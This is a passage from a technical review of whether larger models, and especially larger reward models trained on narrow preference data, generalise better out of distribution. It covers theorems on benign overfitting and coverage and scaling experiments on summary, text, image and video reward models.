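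In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of ten pre-trained networks, for 1 to 10 epochs with different random seeds. For nearly every network, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, mainly because of differences in training time. These models covered a narrow range of ID accuracy. Training sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features widened that range and made the reversal obvious. They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

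ID and OOD accuracy can be inversely related when relying more on a spurious feature raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse relation because they compared too narrow a selection of models. When they kept only the models trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the relation disappeared from their data. Developers who choose a model or a stopping point by ID accuracy can therefore unknowingly discard the model with the best OOD accuracy.

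Label noise can produce a reversal too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the label to the geographic region, making region a spurious feature. They varied the architecture, width, learning rate and weight penalty, and in some runs corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The results depended on whether the networks interpolated:

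| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | exact | positive |
| Noisy | exact | negative |
| Noisy | not exact | positive, but weaker |

The networks in the last row were narrower, had a stronger penalty or stopped training early. A large network can therefore avoid fitting the noise too, if its training stops early enough. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the reversal on these data requires the spurious feature. Preference data can have both noisy labels and spurious features, so a reward model trained until it fits every comparison may show the same reversal.

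Their theorem gives a simple version of the mechanism. A linear classifier has learned small weights on N irrelevant features, perhaps by memorising noisy labels, and the shift changes only those features. Suppose each weight has size 0.01, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 on average in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. The score then changes by −0.005N on average. If an input starts with a score of 1, its average score after the shift is 0.5 at N = 100, which still gives the right answer. At N = 1,000 it is −4, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. If each feature's shift also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score at N = 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so the error is almost certain.

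The average shift matters a great deal in this theorem, where the shift's effects on different features add up. Hao and colleagues instead assume a random shift whose effects largely cancel. Sanyal and colleagues argue that even a slight systematic alignment is enough when there are many irrelevant features. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise and did so by putting weight on more irrelevant features.

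### Separating size from pre-training

Large pre-trained models have often had more data and computation as well as more parameters. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, partly separated these factors by measuring effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. Networks that started from random weights never showed significant effective robustness, whatever their architecture. In pre-trained networks, effective robustness rose to a peak during fine-tuning and then disappeared.

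Among networks pre-trained on the same images, larger ones had higher peaks. Differences in pre-training data can't explain this, but the larger networks were deeper and wider and needed more computation per image. For a network of fixed size, pre-training on more images also raised the peak, until the effect levelled off.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the advantage had vanished by the end of fine-tuning, although some remained on two harder test sets. ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell, so stopping when effective robustness peaked would have meant lower OOD accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high accuracy, but none worked.

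The effect of pre-training also depends on the task. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose both in and out of distribution. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks stayed on the same line as networks trained from random weights, but on photographs from wildlife cameras they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may have prepared the networks for new camera positions, which would help less with satellite images because they are all taken from above.

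*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), a study of a model that learns from images and their captions, reports that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness on natural shifts unchanged.

The training objective can affect OOD accuracy even without pre-training. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all their classifiers from random weights. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers had higher OOD accuracy than discriminative ones with the same ID accuracy. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, ID and OOD accuracy were related in the same way for both kinds, and the generative classifiers scored higher on both measures.

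### Removing parameters

Researchers can also test the role of size by pruning, which means deleting weights from a network. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly removed the least important weights and retrained the rest. They measured the largest share of weights they could remove before error rose by more than half a percentage point. The table shows this share for clean test images and for corrupted ones, such as images with added noise or fog.

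| Network and training data | Removable, clean images | Removable, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

Many weights that seemed unnecessary on clean images were useful on corrupted ones. For some kinds of noise, removing almost any weights from ResNet20 raised the error beyond the limit. Corruption increased this network's error by up to about 2 points more after pruning individual weights than before, and by up to about 3 points more after removing whole filters.

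The smaller networks did have the capacity to handle corrupted images, however. When Liebenwein and colleagues included some corruptions in training and tested on others, they could again remove about 85% of ResNet20's weights. They caution that the training and test corruptions were similar in type, so this remedy may not work for a shift that developers did not anticipate.

Some pruning methods improve OOD accuracy. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on five networks, removing 50% to 95% of the weights. Pruning after training, or gradually during training, reduced accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A third approach trains the network, prunes it, resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trains again. This approach moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

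The largest gains on corrupted images came from methods that start with a large random network and use the training data to choose which weights to keep, without ever training the weights. Accuracy on clean images was sometimes slightly lower than for the full network. At high pruning rates, these methods did better when the original network was larger. Extra parameters may therefore make it easier to find a good small network, even if the finished network works without them.

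### Results from 2026

Newer experiments also find that larger models can have lower OOD error but a wider gap between their error on familiar and shifted inputs. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well five network architectures, each in three pre-trained sizes, forecast changes over time in eight kinds of simulated physical system. The models were trained on three combinations of starting conditions and time steps and tested on 25.

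For time steps outside the training range, the average ratio of a model's error to its error on familiar conditions was 4.22 for the small models and 6.28 for the large ones. This ratio can be higher for a larger model even if its errors are lower on both familiar and shifted conditions. For example, if error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 on familiar conditions and from 0.42 to 0.31 on shifted ones, the ratio rises from 4.2 to 6.2. Chu and colleagues report that larger or pre-trained models often improved more on familiar conditions than on shifted ones.

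Larger models sometimes did worse in absolute terms. Averaged over all 25 conditions, the largest size was best for 23 of the 40 combinations of architecture and physical system. In a quarter of the comparisons, a medium or large model had a higher error than the small one. To separate the effect of size from that of pre-training, Chu and colleagues also compared medium-sized models with and without pre-training. Pre-training did not reliably help either, and increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations.

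Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided the problem of unknown pre-training data in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by training small transformers (the architecture behind language models) from scratch. Each model received 1,000 input–output pairs and had to write an arithmetic program that reproduced them. The researchers listed about 7 million possible programs and chose training sets of a million programs that emphasised variety in structure, behaviour or both. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

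| Training set emphasised | Test: both | Test: behaviour | Test: structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model trained on varied behaviour was by far the best on its own kind of test, but its accuracy was about two thirds lower on the other two. Training on both kinds of variety gave nearly the same accuracy on all three tests. The choice of training programs therefore made a large difference to OOD accuracy, even with their number fixed.

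Voigt and colleagues also tested the models on programs outside the range of the training data. The models solved 13.1% whether the programs' behaviour was familiar or unfamiliar, but unfamiliar structure reduced accuracy from 18.8% to 13.0%. Increasing the models from 2 to 8 layers improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but widened the gap between them. Accuracy rose by a similar amount each time computation was multiplied by the same factor. The larger models used more computation as well as more parameters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of parameter count. Training also stopped when validation loss stopped improving, so these models may not have interpolated their training data as the theorems require.

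## Deciding whether the theorems apply to a reward model

Reward model training breaks most of the assumptions behind the favourable theorems. Narrow comparisons leave some features untested, and optimisation favours the responses a reward model overrates. Both problems matter more than the change of loss function. The table compares the assumptions of Hao and colleagues with common practice.

| Theorem | Usual reward model |
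|---|---|
| Squared loss on numerical labels | Logistic loss on pairs |
| Exact fit to every label | One or a few passes through the data |
| Random, fixed features | Pre-trained features that fine-tuning changes |
| Label noise independent of the input | Disagreement linked to style and unclear tasks |
| Shift independent of the input and the noise | Responses selected for high scores |

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists such gaps between theory and practice as an open problem that requires either reasonable assurance that the gaps are harmless or a theory that accounts for them.

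### Logistic loss on pairs

Let φ(x, y) be a list of features of prompt x and response y, and let a linear reward model give the score w·φ(x, y). For each training pair, define

z = φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)

The model ranks the pair correctly if the margin w·z is positive, so training with the logistic loss is binary classification with feature differences as inputs.

If some w ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges, up to scale, to the minimum-norm classifier described earlier, which gives every pair a margin of at least 1. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) derives conditions under which this classifier is also the minimum-norm least-squares solution, which gives every pair a margin of exactly 1. The main condition is that the noise vectors in different inputs are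 nearly perpendicular. Changing one pair's margin then hardly affects the others, so a margin above 1 would only make w larger. Under these conditions, squared and logistic loss lead to the same ranking.

They also prove that benign overfitting occurs in classification with noisy labels. In a simple version of their model, z is a fixed vector μ plus noise of variance 1 in each of p features, and random errors reverse a fraction η of the n labels. Up to constants, the classifier's error rate exceeds η by at most

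η·n/p + 1/s² + p/(n·s⁴)

where s is the length of μ. The first term is the cost of fitting reversed labels, and it shrinks as p grows. The last term can move either way. With 1,000 comparisons, 10 million features and s = 20, it is about 0.06. Adding 90 million features that carry no signal raises it to 0.6. If each new feature carries as much signal as each old one, it falls to 0.006. Extra features therefore help only if they carry enough signal, even in distribution, which is the only case this theorem covers.

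Preference data can also violate the perpendicularity condition. When a rater ranks responses A, B and C to one prompt, the pairs (A, B) and (A, C) share a response. If the features of the three responses are independent and equally variable, the angle between the two pairs' feature differences is about 60 degrees, not 90. Using one pair per prompt avoids this overlap, though differences from a narrow set of prompts may still resemble one another.

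*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that in reinforcement learning theory too, moving from squared to logistic loss only adds constants and leaves the dependence on sample size and data coverage unchanged. Those constants can be large. In the bound from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the corresponding factor is 2 + e^b + e^(−b), where b limits the size of the scores. The factor is 9.5 at b = 2 and 150 at b = 5. It grows because raters nearly always choose a response that is far better than the other, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

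### Stopping before the model fits every label

Developers often train reward models for only one epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly led to overfitting. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), on DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, also describes reward models trained for one epoch, without dropout or other regularisation. *Command A* (2025), on a language model from Cohere, reports that performance collapsed when reward models were trained on the same data a second time.

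Other developers train for longer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained eight of its 18 best reward models for two epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in held-out accuracy even after five epochs, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used five epochs on preferences for 1,000 prompts. A model trained for this many epochs may still not fit every label, so a developer has to check training accuracy before applying a theorem about interpolation.

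Some preference data cannot be interpolated by any reward model, however large. If the labels put A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of scores satisfies all three. The same is true when raters give one pair opposite labels. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a pair of summaries, from the data of Stiennon and colleagues, on which raters split 11 to 11. A model trained on all 22 votes fits them best by giving the two summaries equal scores.

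Soft labels also prevent the margins from growing without limit. Cohere used a target probability of 0.999 for its most reliable pairs and 0.5 for ties. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9 for the most reliable pairs and 0 for ties, so the convergence result for logistic loss doesn't apply.

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analyse a model whose training stops early. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Im and Li keep the model's internal features fixed, train only its output layer, and assume single-token responses. The prompts form two clusters for each of K human values, one that fits the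 value and one that opposes it, with Q training examples per cluster.

They stop training when no margin exceeds log 3, or about 1.1. Under their assumptions, every training pair already has a positive margin with high probability, though the loss is still within a constant factor of where it started. The error rate on new pairs from the same distribution is at most

2KQ²·e^(−Q/45)

For 10 values, this expression is 75 at Q = 500, which is too large to guarantee anything, but it falls to 0.055 at Q = 875 and 0.0045 at Q = 1,000. However, the theorem holds only with probability at least 1 minus a second expression. For 10 values, that second expression stays above 1 until Q exceeds about 160,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes.

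The theorem doesn't require over-parameterisation either. It allows at most 5Q features, whereas Hao and colleagues require at least n⁴ input dimensions. The theorem's prediction about diversity did hold in practice. When Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, test error rose almost linearly with the number of values.

The theorems' guarantees cover only the training distribution, but the equation for the margins also applies to prompts outside it. Each training example changes a new prompt's margin in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' features. If the new prompt's features are perpendicular to those of every training prompt, its margin stays at zero throughout training, and the model keeps whatever preference it had before training.

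### Features from pre-training

Unlike a random feature model, a reward model starts with features from pre-training, and fine-tuning usually changes them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that holding the features φ fixed is therefore a simplification.

The source of the features can matter more than the amount of preference data. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained on preferences about which of two jump pads a video-game agent should reach. With features from the pre-trained agent, accuracy was about 90% after 100 comparisons and eventually reached 100%. With a random encoder, accuracy for the right-hand pad fell to about 20% as comparisons were added. The paper suggests that this reward model learned to prefer short routes from one starting point, where 84% of the successful routes to that pad began. The comparison did not vary the number of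 parameters, but it shows that results for random features can be a poor guide to results for pre-trained ones.

### Disagreement that follows a pattern

Benign overfitting requires the label errors to be unrelated across examples. We can't tell whether they are from agreement rates like the 73% to 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled preference data into ten categories and traced most of them to causes such as unclear tasks and response style, not simple noise.

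Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers and 40% prefer the shorter. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores the longer answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Best-of-n selection then chooses the longer answer every time, against the preference of 40% of raters. A larger model may estimate the 0.41 more precisely, but that doesn't help the minority. Their choices all depend on the same feature, length, so they don't cancel out as independent errors would.

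Sometimes no single score can reproduce the pattern of preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training then finds the closest probabilities that scores can produce, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions). In their test on 131,072 synthetic comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 when it was not, although training recovered nearly the same scores in both cases. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

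### Features that the comparisons never varied

The linear reward model shows which OOD errors remain whatever the loss or stopping time. As in the two-weight example at the start, gradient descent from zero keeps w a weighted sum of the training inputs, which here are the differences z. Now split the difference for a new pair into a + b, where a is a combination of training differences and b is perpendicular to all of them. The model's margin is w·a, because w·b = 0. If the true rule is w*, the error in the margin is

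(w − w*)·a − w*·b

More comparisons of the same kind can reduce the first term. They cannot change the second, because they contain no information about b.

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is better in correctness by 1 and also longer by 1. One feature encodes correctness and c identical features encode length. The minimum-norm solution with a margin of 1 gives every feature the weight 1/(1 + c). For a new pair in which the correct answer is shorter by 1, the margin is

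(1 − c)/(1 + c)

| Length features | Weight of each feature | Margin of the correct, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

With one length feature, the model gives both answers the same score, and with three it scores the wrong one higher. Every training pair has the same difference vector, so stopping early shortens w without changing the ranking.

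If correctness also has several features, with a for correctness and c for length, the margin becomes (a − c)/(a + c). Tripling both a and c leaves the margin unchanged. A larger model does better if its ratio of correctness features to length features is higher, and worse if that ratio is lower. We can't tell which will happen from the parameter count alone.

Changing the training data solves the problem more directly. If we add one training pair in which the correct answer is shorter, the minimum-norm solution gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, for any c. A model stopped early needs many more such pairs. After the first gradient step with c = 3, it ranks them correctly only if they make up more than a third of the data. Full training has the advantage in this example because the labels are clean and the model has no spare features to memorise the exception, whereas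 the large models of Sagawa and colleagues did have such features.

Now suppose that both answers in every training pair were equally polite. The politeness entry of z is always zero, so the feature gets a weight of zero, however many copies of it a wider model has. A new pair that differs only in politeness then gets a margin of zero. A real reward model may give that pair a nonzero margin, because a randomly initialised output layer keeps its initial weight on politeness, and fine-tuning can change politeness features while adjusting others. In both cases, the training comparisons don't determine the margin.

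Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in the same way. As *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves every preference unchanged. A fixed cutoff, such as rejecting every response that scores below zero, therefore needs information that pairwise comparisons do not provide.

### How well the comparisons cover later responses

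Coverage theory extends this argument to features that varied a little. Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward with d known features and n comparisons. Their bound on the error of a coefficient along a direction in which z has mean square v is, up to constants,

√(d/(n·v))

With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.1 at v = 1 and 1 at v = 0.01. At v = 0 it gives no limit. The bound is also weak when features outnumber comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* cautions that a bound of this type does not automatically apply to over-parameterised neural reward models.

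A small average error can still lead to bad choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This can happen when the data almost never include one of the responses, because its estimate stays noisy and the procedure selects it whenever the noise raises that estimate above the others. Their remedy, pessimism, subtracts from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In general, pessimism needs good coverage only of the responses that the best policy would give. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees without pessimism, but still measures how well the data cover the relevant responses.

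*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a theorem that DPO needs data covering all responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it can explore. But generating new responses during reinforcement learning does not fill gaps in the reward model's training data unless people compare those responses.

Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of coverage, connectivity, that also works for neural networks. For two reward models from the same class, it uses the ratio of the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs to the variance of the difference between their scores on test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of models in the class. It is near zero if two models can agree on the training comparisons but disagree widely on the test responses. Enlarging the class cannot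 raise it, so the resulting error bound gives no reason to expect a benefit from size. But like the older bounds, it describes the worst case rather than the model that training finds.

One experiment measured connectivity on real data by training a linear output layer on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model.

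| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which emphasise safety, gave the lowest accuracy. Connectivity doesn't predict the full accuracy ranking, and four datasets with one test set are limited evidence. Still, a developer can compute connectivity from the training pairs and a sample of later responses without collecting new labels.

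### Shifts that depend on the model's errors

A shift along the fitted noise does far more harm than a shift of the same size in a random direction. In the earlier linear example, with 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions (each about 100 units long), fitting the noise adds a vector of length about 0.1σ to the weights, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. Moving a new input 10 units in a random direction changes the prediction by about 0.01σ, while moving it 10 units along the noise vector changes the prediction by about σ, a hundred times as much.

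Extra dimensions make a random shift less harmful, but they do not help against an aligned shift that is a fixed fraction of the input's length. An aligned shift becomes more harmful with more training examples, because the model has fitted more noise. At 10,000 examples, and with enough dimensions to keep the inputs nearly perpendicular, an aligned shift of a tenth of the input's length changes the prediction by 10σ. Hao and colleagues cite a proof by two of them that the adversarial error of such models grows without limit as the training set grows, and that over-parameterisation makes the models more vulnerable.

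Selecting responses by score is weaker than a deliberate attack, but which responses are selected still depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The response with the highest score then has an expected error of 1.77. If a larger reward model halves the standard deviation, this falls to 0.88. Extra parameters could therefore reduce the overrating that selection causes if they reduce the errors on the responses the policy produces, but the theorems for independent shifts do not establish that they do.

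## Choosing the size of a reward model for narrow preference data

Experiments on trained reward models partly fill the gap that the theorems leave. Larger models usually rank responses more accurately on shifted data, with each doubling of the parameter count typically adding 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The gain is most reliable when a more capable base model can recognise the better answer, and much less reliable when two rules fit the training comparisons equally well but give different rankings on the new inputs.

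### Summaries of posts and news articles

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size and about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the model would take roughly three times as many comparisons. The full training set took thousands of hours to label, so using a larger model was probably the cheaper way to gain accuracy.

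Those held-out comparisons came from the same narrow range of Reddit summaries as the training data. The table gives results, in percent, for three further tests on other inputs. In the first, the reward models judged summaries of news articles. In the second, labelers made a small edit to improve a summary, and the model had to prefer the edited version. In the third, the wrong version swapped the roles of the people in the story.

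| Test | 1.3B | 6.7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Small improvements | 79.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Swapped roles | 92.9 | 97.2 | – |

Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters is about 2.4 doublings, which should add 4.3 points at the in-distribution rate. The gain on news summaries was 4.1 points, so nearly all of the expected benefit carried over to the new kind of text. The larger model also agreed with labelers almost as often as they agree with one another.

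An average like this can hide a specific weakness. When the improving edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The gap between the model and people was 14 points on these edits but about 1 point on improving edits overall.

### When the shift separates two rules

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts for reward models, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. To compare model sizes, they trained base models with 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on the same comparisons within each shift.

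Many of the shifts are simply large. For example, a model trained on Python problems judges answers about US history, or one trained on easy puzzles judges hard ones. Accuracy on these shifts rose with model size, and the largest model scored 84% on US history after training only on Python. Larger base models know more about the new subject, which explains part of the rise, but accuracy rose faster with size in the fine-tuned models than in the base models.

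Each of the other shifts tests whether the model has learned a particular wrong rule. In one, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in testing. In another, the prompt offers the responder $100 to disobey an instruction, and the better response obeys it anyway. On average, larger models did no better on these shifts. The linear analysis suggests this is because no model, whatever its size, can learn which property matters from comparisons in which the better response is always shorter.

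Pre-training may affect how a reward model generalises when the preference comparisons are consistent with more than one rule. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a baseline that picks whichever response the base language model finds more probable. On the test examples, the 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with this baseline 70% of the time and with the correct label only 66% of the time. The overlap between the reward models' mistakes and the baseline's grew with model size. The baseline's accuracy on the training data barely predicted this overlap, so the reward models had apparently not just learned from that data that probable responses are better. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pre-training text are more salient to the model, but they call their evidence for this weak.

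The failures were fairly predictable from smaller models. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.90 with that of the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.74 with that of the 3-billion-parameter model, which comes from a different model family.

### More comparisons of the same kind

More training data from the same source often does little to improve a reward model's accuracy on inputs from a different distribution. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes from four preference datasets. More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but the 7-billion-parameter models gained least from each doubling. With HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about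 helpfulness and harmlessness, a tenth to a quarter of the data was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy.

Shen and colleagues tested shifted inputs with RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety questions. For most datasets and question types, a larger sample did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. At every sample size, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They found the same pattern at all model sizes, so a larger model did not make up for a poorly matched dataset.

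The image-question reward models of Li, Wen and colleagues, described earlier, also gained little on other datasets from more data of the same kind.

### From 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, made the largest comparison of sizes with the training data held fixed. They took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counted the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass. They then measured the loss on three kinds of test:

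- **Adversarial:** the worse answer reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question. The loss fell at every model size as training went on.
- **Objective:** one answer is correct, as in mathematics or programming. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
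- **Subjective:** the label records what a person or GPT-4 liked better. More training did not help at any size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

Style explains part of the subjective result. The reward models relied on length more than the voters did, but less so as model size and data increased. Many of the test labels, however, favour long and formatted responses. After Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the labels from GPT-4. Larger reward models therefore relied less on a shortcut, unlike the large image classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues. One difference is that the reward models were trained on 15 million pairs, each used only once.

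Few developers have 15 million comparisons, so a second experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the usual case. They fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter base models on three smaller datasets, without the forum data: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a mixture from the RLHFlow project (800,000). Both sizes trained on the same pairs. The table averages their style-corrected accuracies within each type of test and shows the change from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

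| Type of test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (3 tests) | 78.3 → 80.2 | 79.7 → 80.9 | 81.0 → 82.0 |
| Objective (8 tests) | 67.3 → 69.7 | 68.1 → 72.2 | 72.4 → 78.1 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | 79.5 → 83.0 | 79.8 → 84.0 | 82.4 → 85.9 |
| Safety (4 tests) | 88.4 → 89.2 | 89.2 → 90.0 | 86.3 → 87.0 |

The larger model has the higher average in every cell, even with 7,000 comparisons, or about 10 million parameters per comparison. This is good evidence that a very large model need not overfit a small preference dataset. But the gain is small for a tenfold increase in model size. On objective tests it rises from 2.4 points with the smallest dataset to 5.7 with the largest, so a large model seems to need many comparisons before its knowledge shows up in its scores. The datasets also differ in content and labelling, so dataset size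 may not be the only cause of this rise.

With 7,000 comparisons, however, the larger model did worse on one programming test, one mathematics test and one harmlessness test. It did worse on the harmlessness test with all three datasets.

In the same experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model had a higher average over all 18 tests when it started from a version already trained on the 15 million forum pairs instead of from the plain base model. The table compares this gain with the gain from using the 72-billion-parameter model without the forum data.

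| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no forum data | Gain from forum data | Gain from 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 75.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 comparisons | 76.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 800,000 comparisons | 78.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

With only 7,000 comparisons, training on the forum data improved the small model slightly more than making it ten times larger did. The forum pairs cost nothing to label because the votes already existed. With the larger datasets, increasing the model's size helped more than the forum data did.

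A reward model trained on a narrow subject can still work well on others. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on StackExchange's mathematics board, and on five general benchmarks it scored within 2.5 points of one trained on the whole site. Reddit covers far more subjects, yet the model trained on Reddit votes scored between 3 and 17 points lower than the StackExchange model. What voters reward probably matters more here than the range of topics.

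### Image and video reward models

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested reward models of five sizes, from 1 to 26 billion parameters, on a single distribution shift. Each model compares a generated image with a reference image, and the reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the generated one is better. The in-distribution test has 2,500 pairs held out from the training set, and the OOD test has over 4,000 pairs from two public image datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

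| | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 64.7 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| OOD | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |

About three quarters of the OOD gain came in the step from 8 to 26 billion parameters. With 4,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so this 9-point jump is not sampling noise, but the difference between 1 and 2 billion parameters could be. It is unclear whether the models of all five sizes were trained on the same data, so the jump may not be due to size.

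In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to the right size. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 4 points higher than the 4-billion one in distribution but 2.3 points lower out of distribution. Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to fine-tune image generators and had people check how well the images matched their prompts. Seedream-3.0 scored 75.3 after training with the 2-billion-parameter reward model and 79.5 with the 4-billion one, while FLUX.1-dev scored nearly the same with both (72.4 and 72.2). The 26-billion-parameter reward model gave the best result for both generators.

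The gains seem to stop earlier for video. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 250,000 videos from their own generators and tested them on 50,000 videos from other companies' generators. One task was to spot deformed bodies and impossible physics, and the other was to judge whether the video matched its prompt. The margin in the table is the average difference in score between good and bad videos.

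| Task and measure | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and deformity, ID accuracy | 76.3 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Physics and deformity, OOD accuracy | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Physics and deformity, OOD margin | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.19 |
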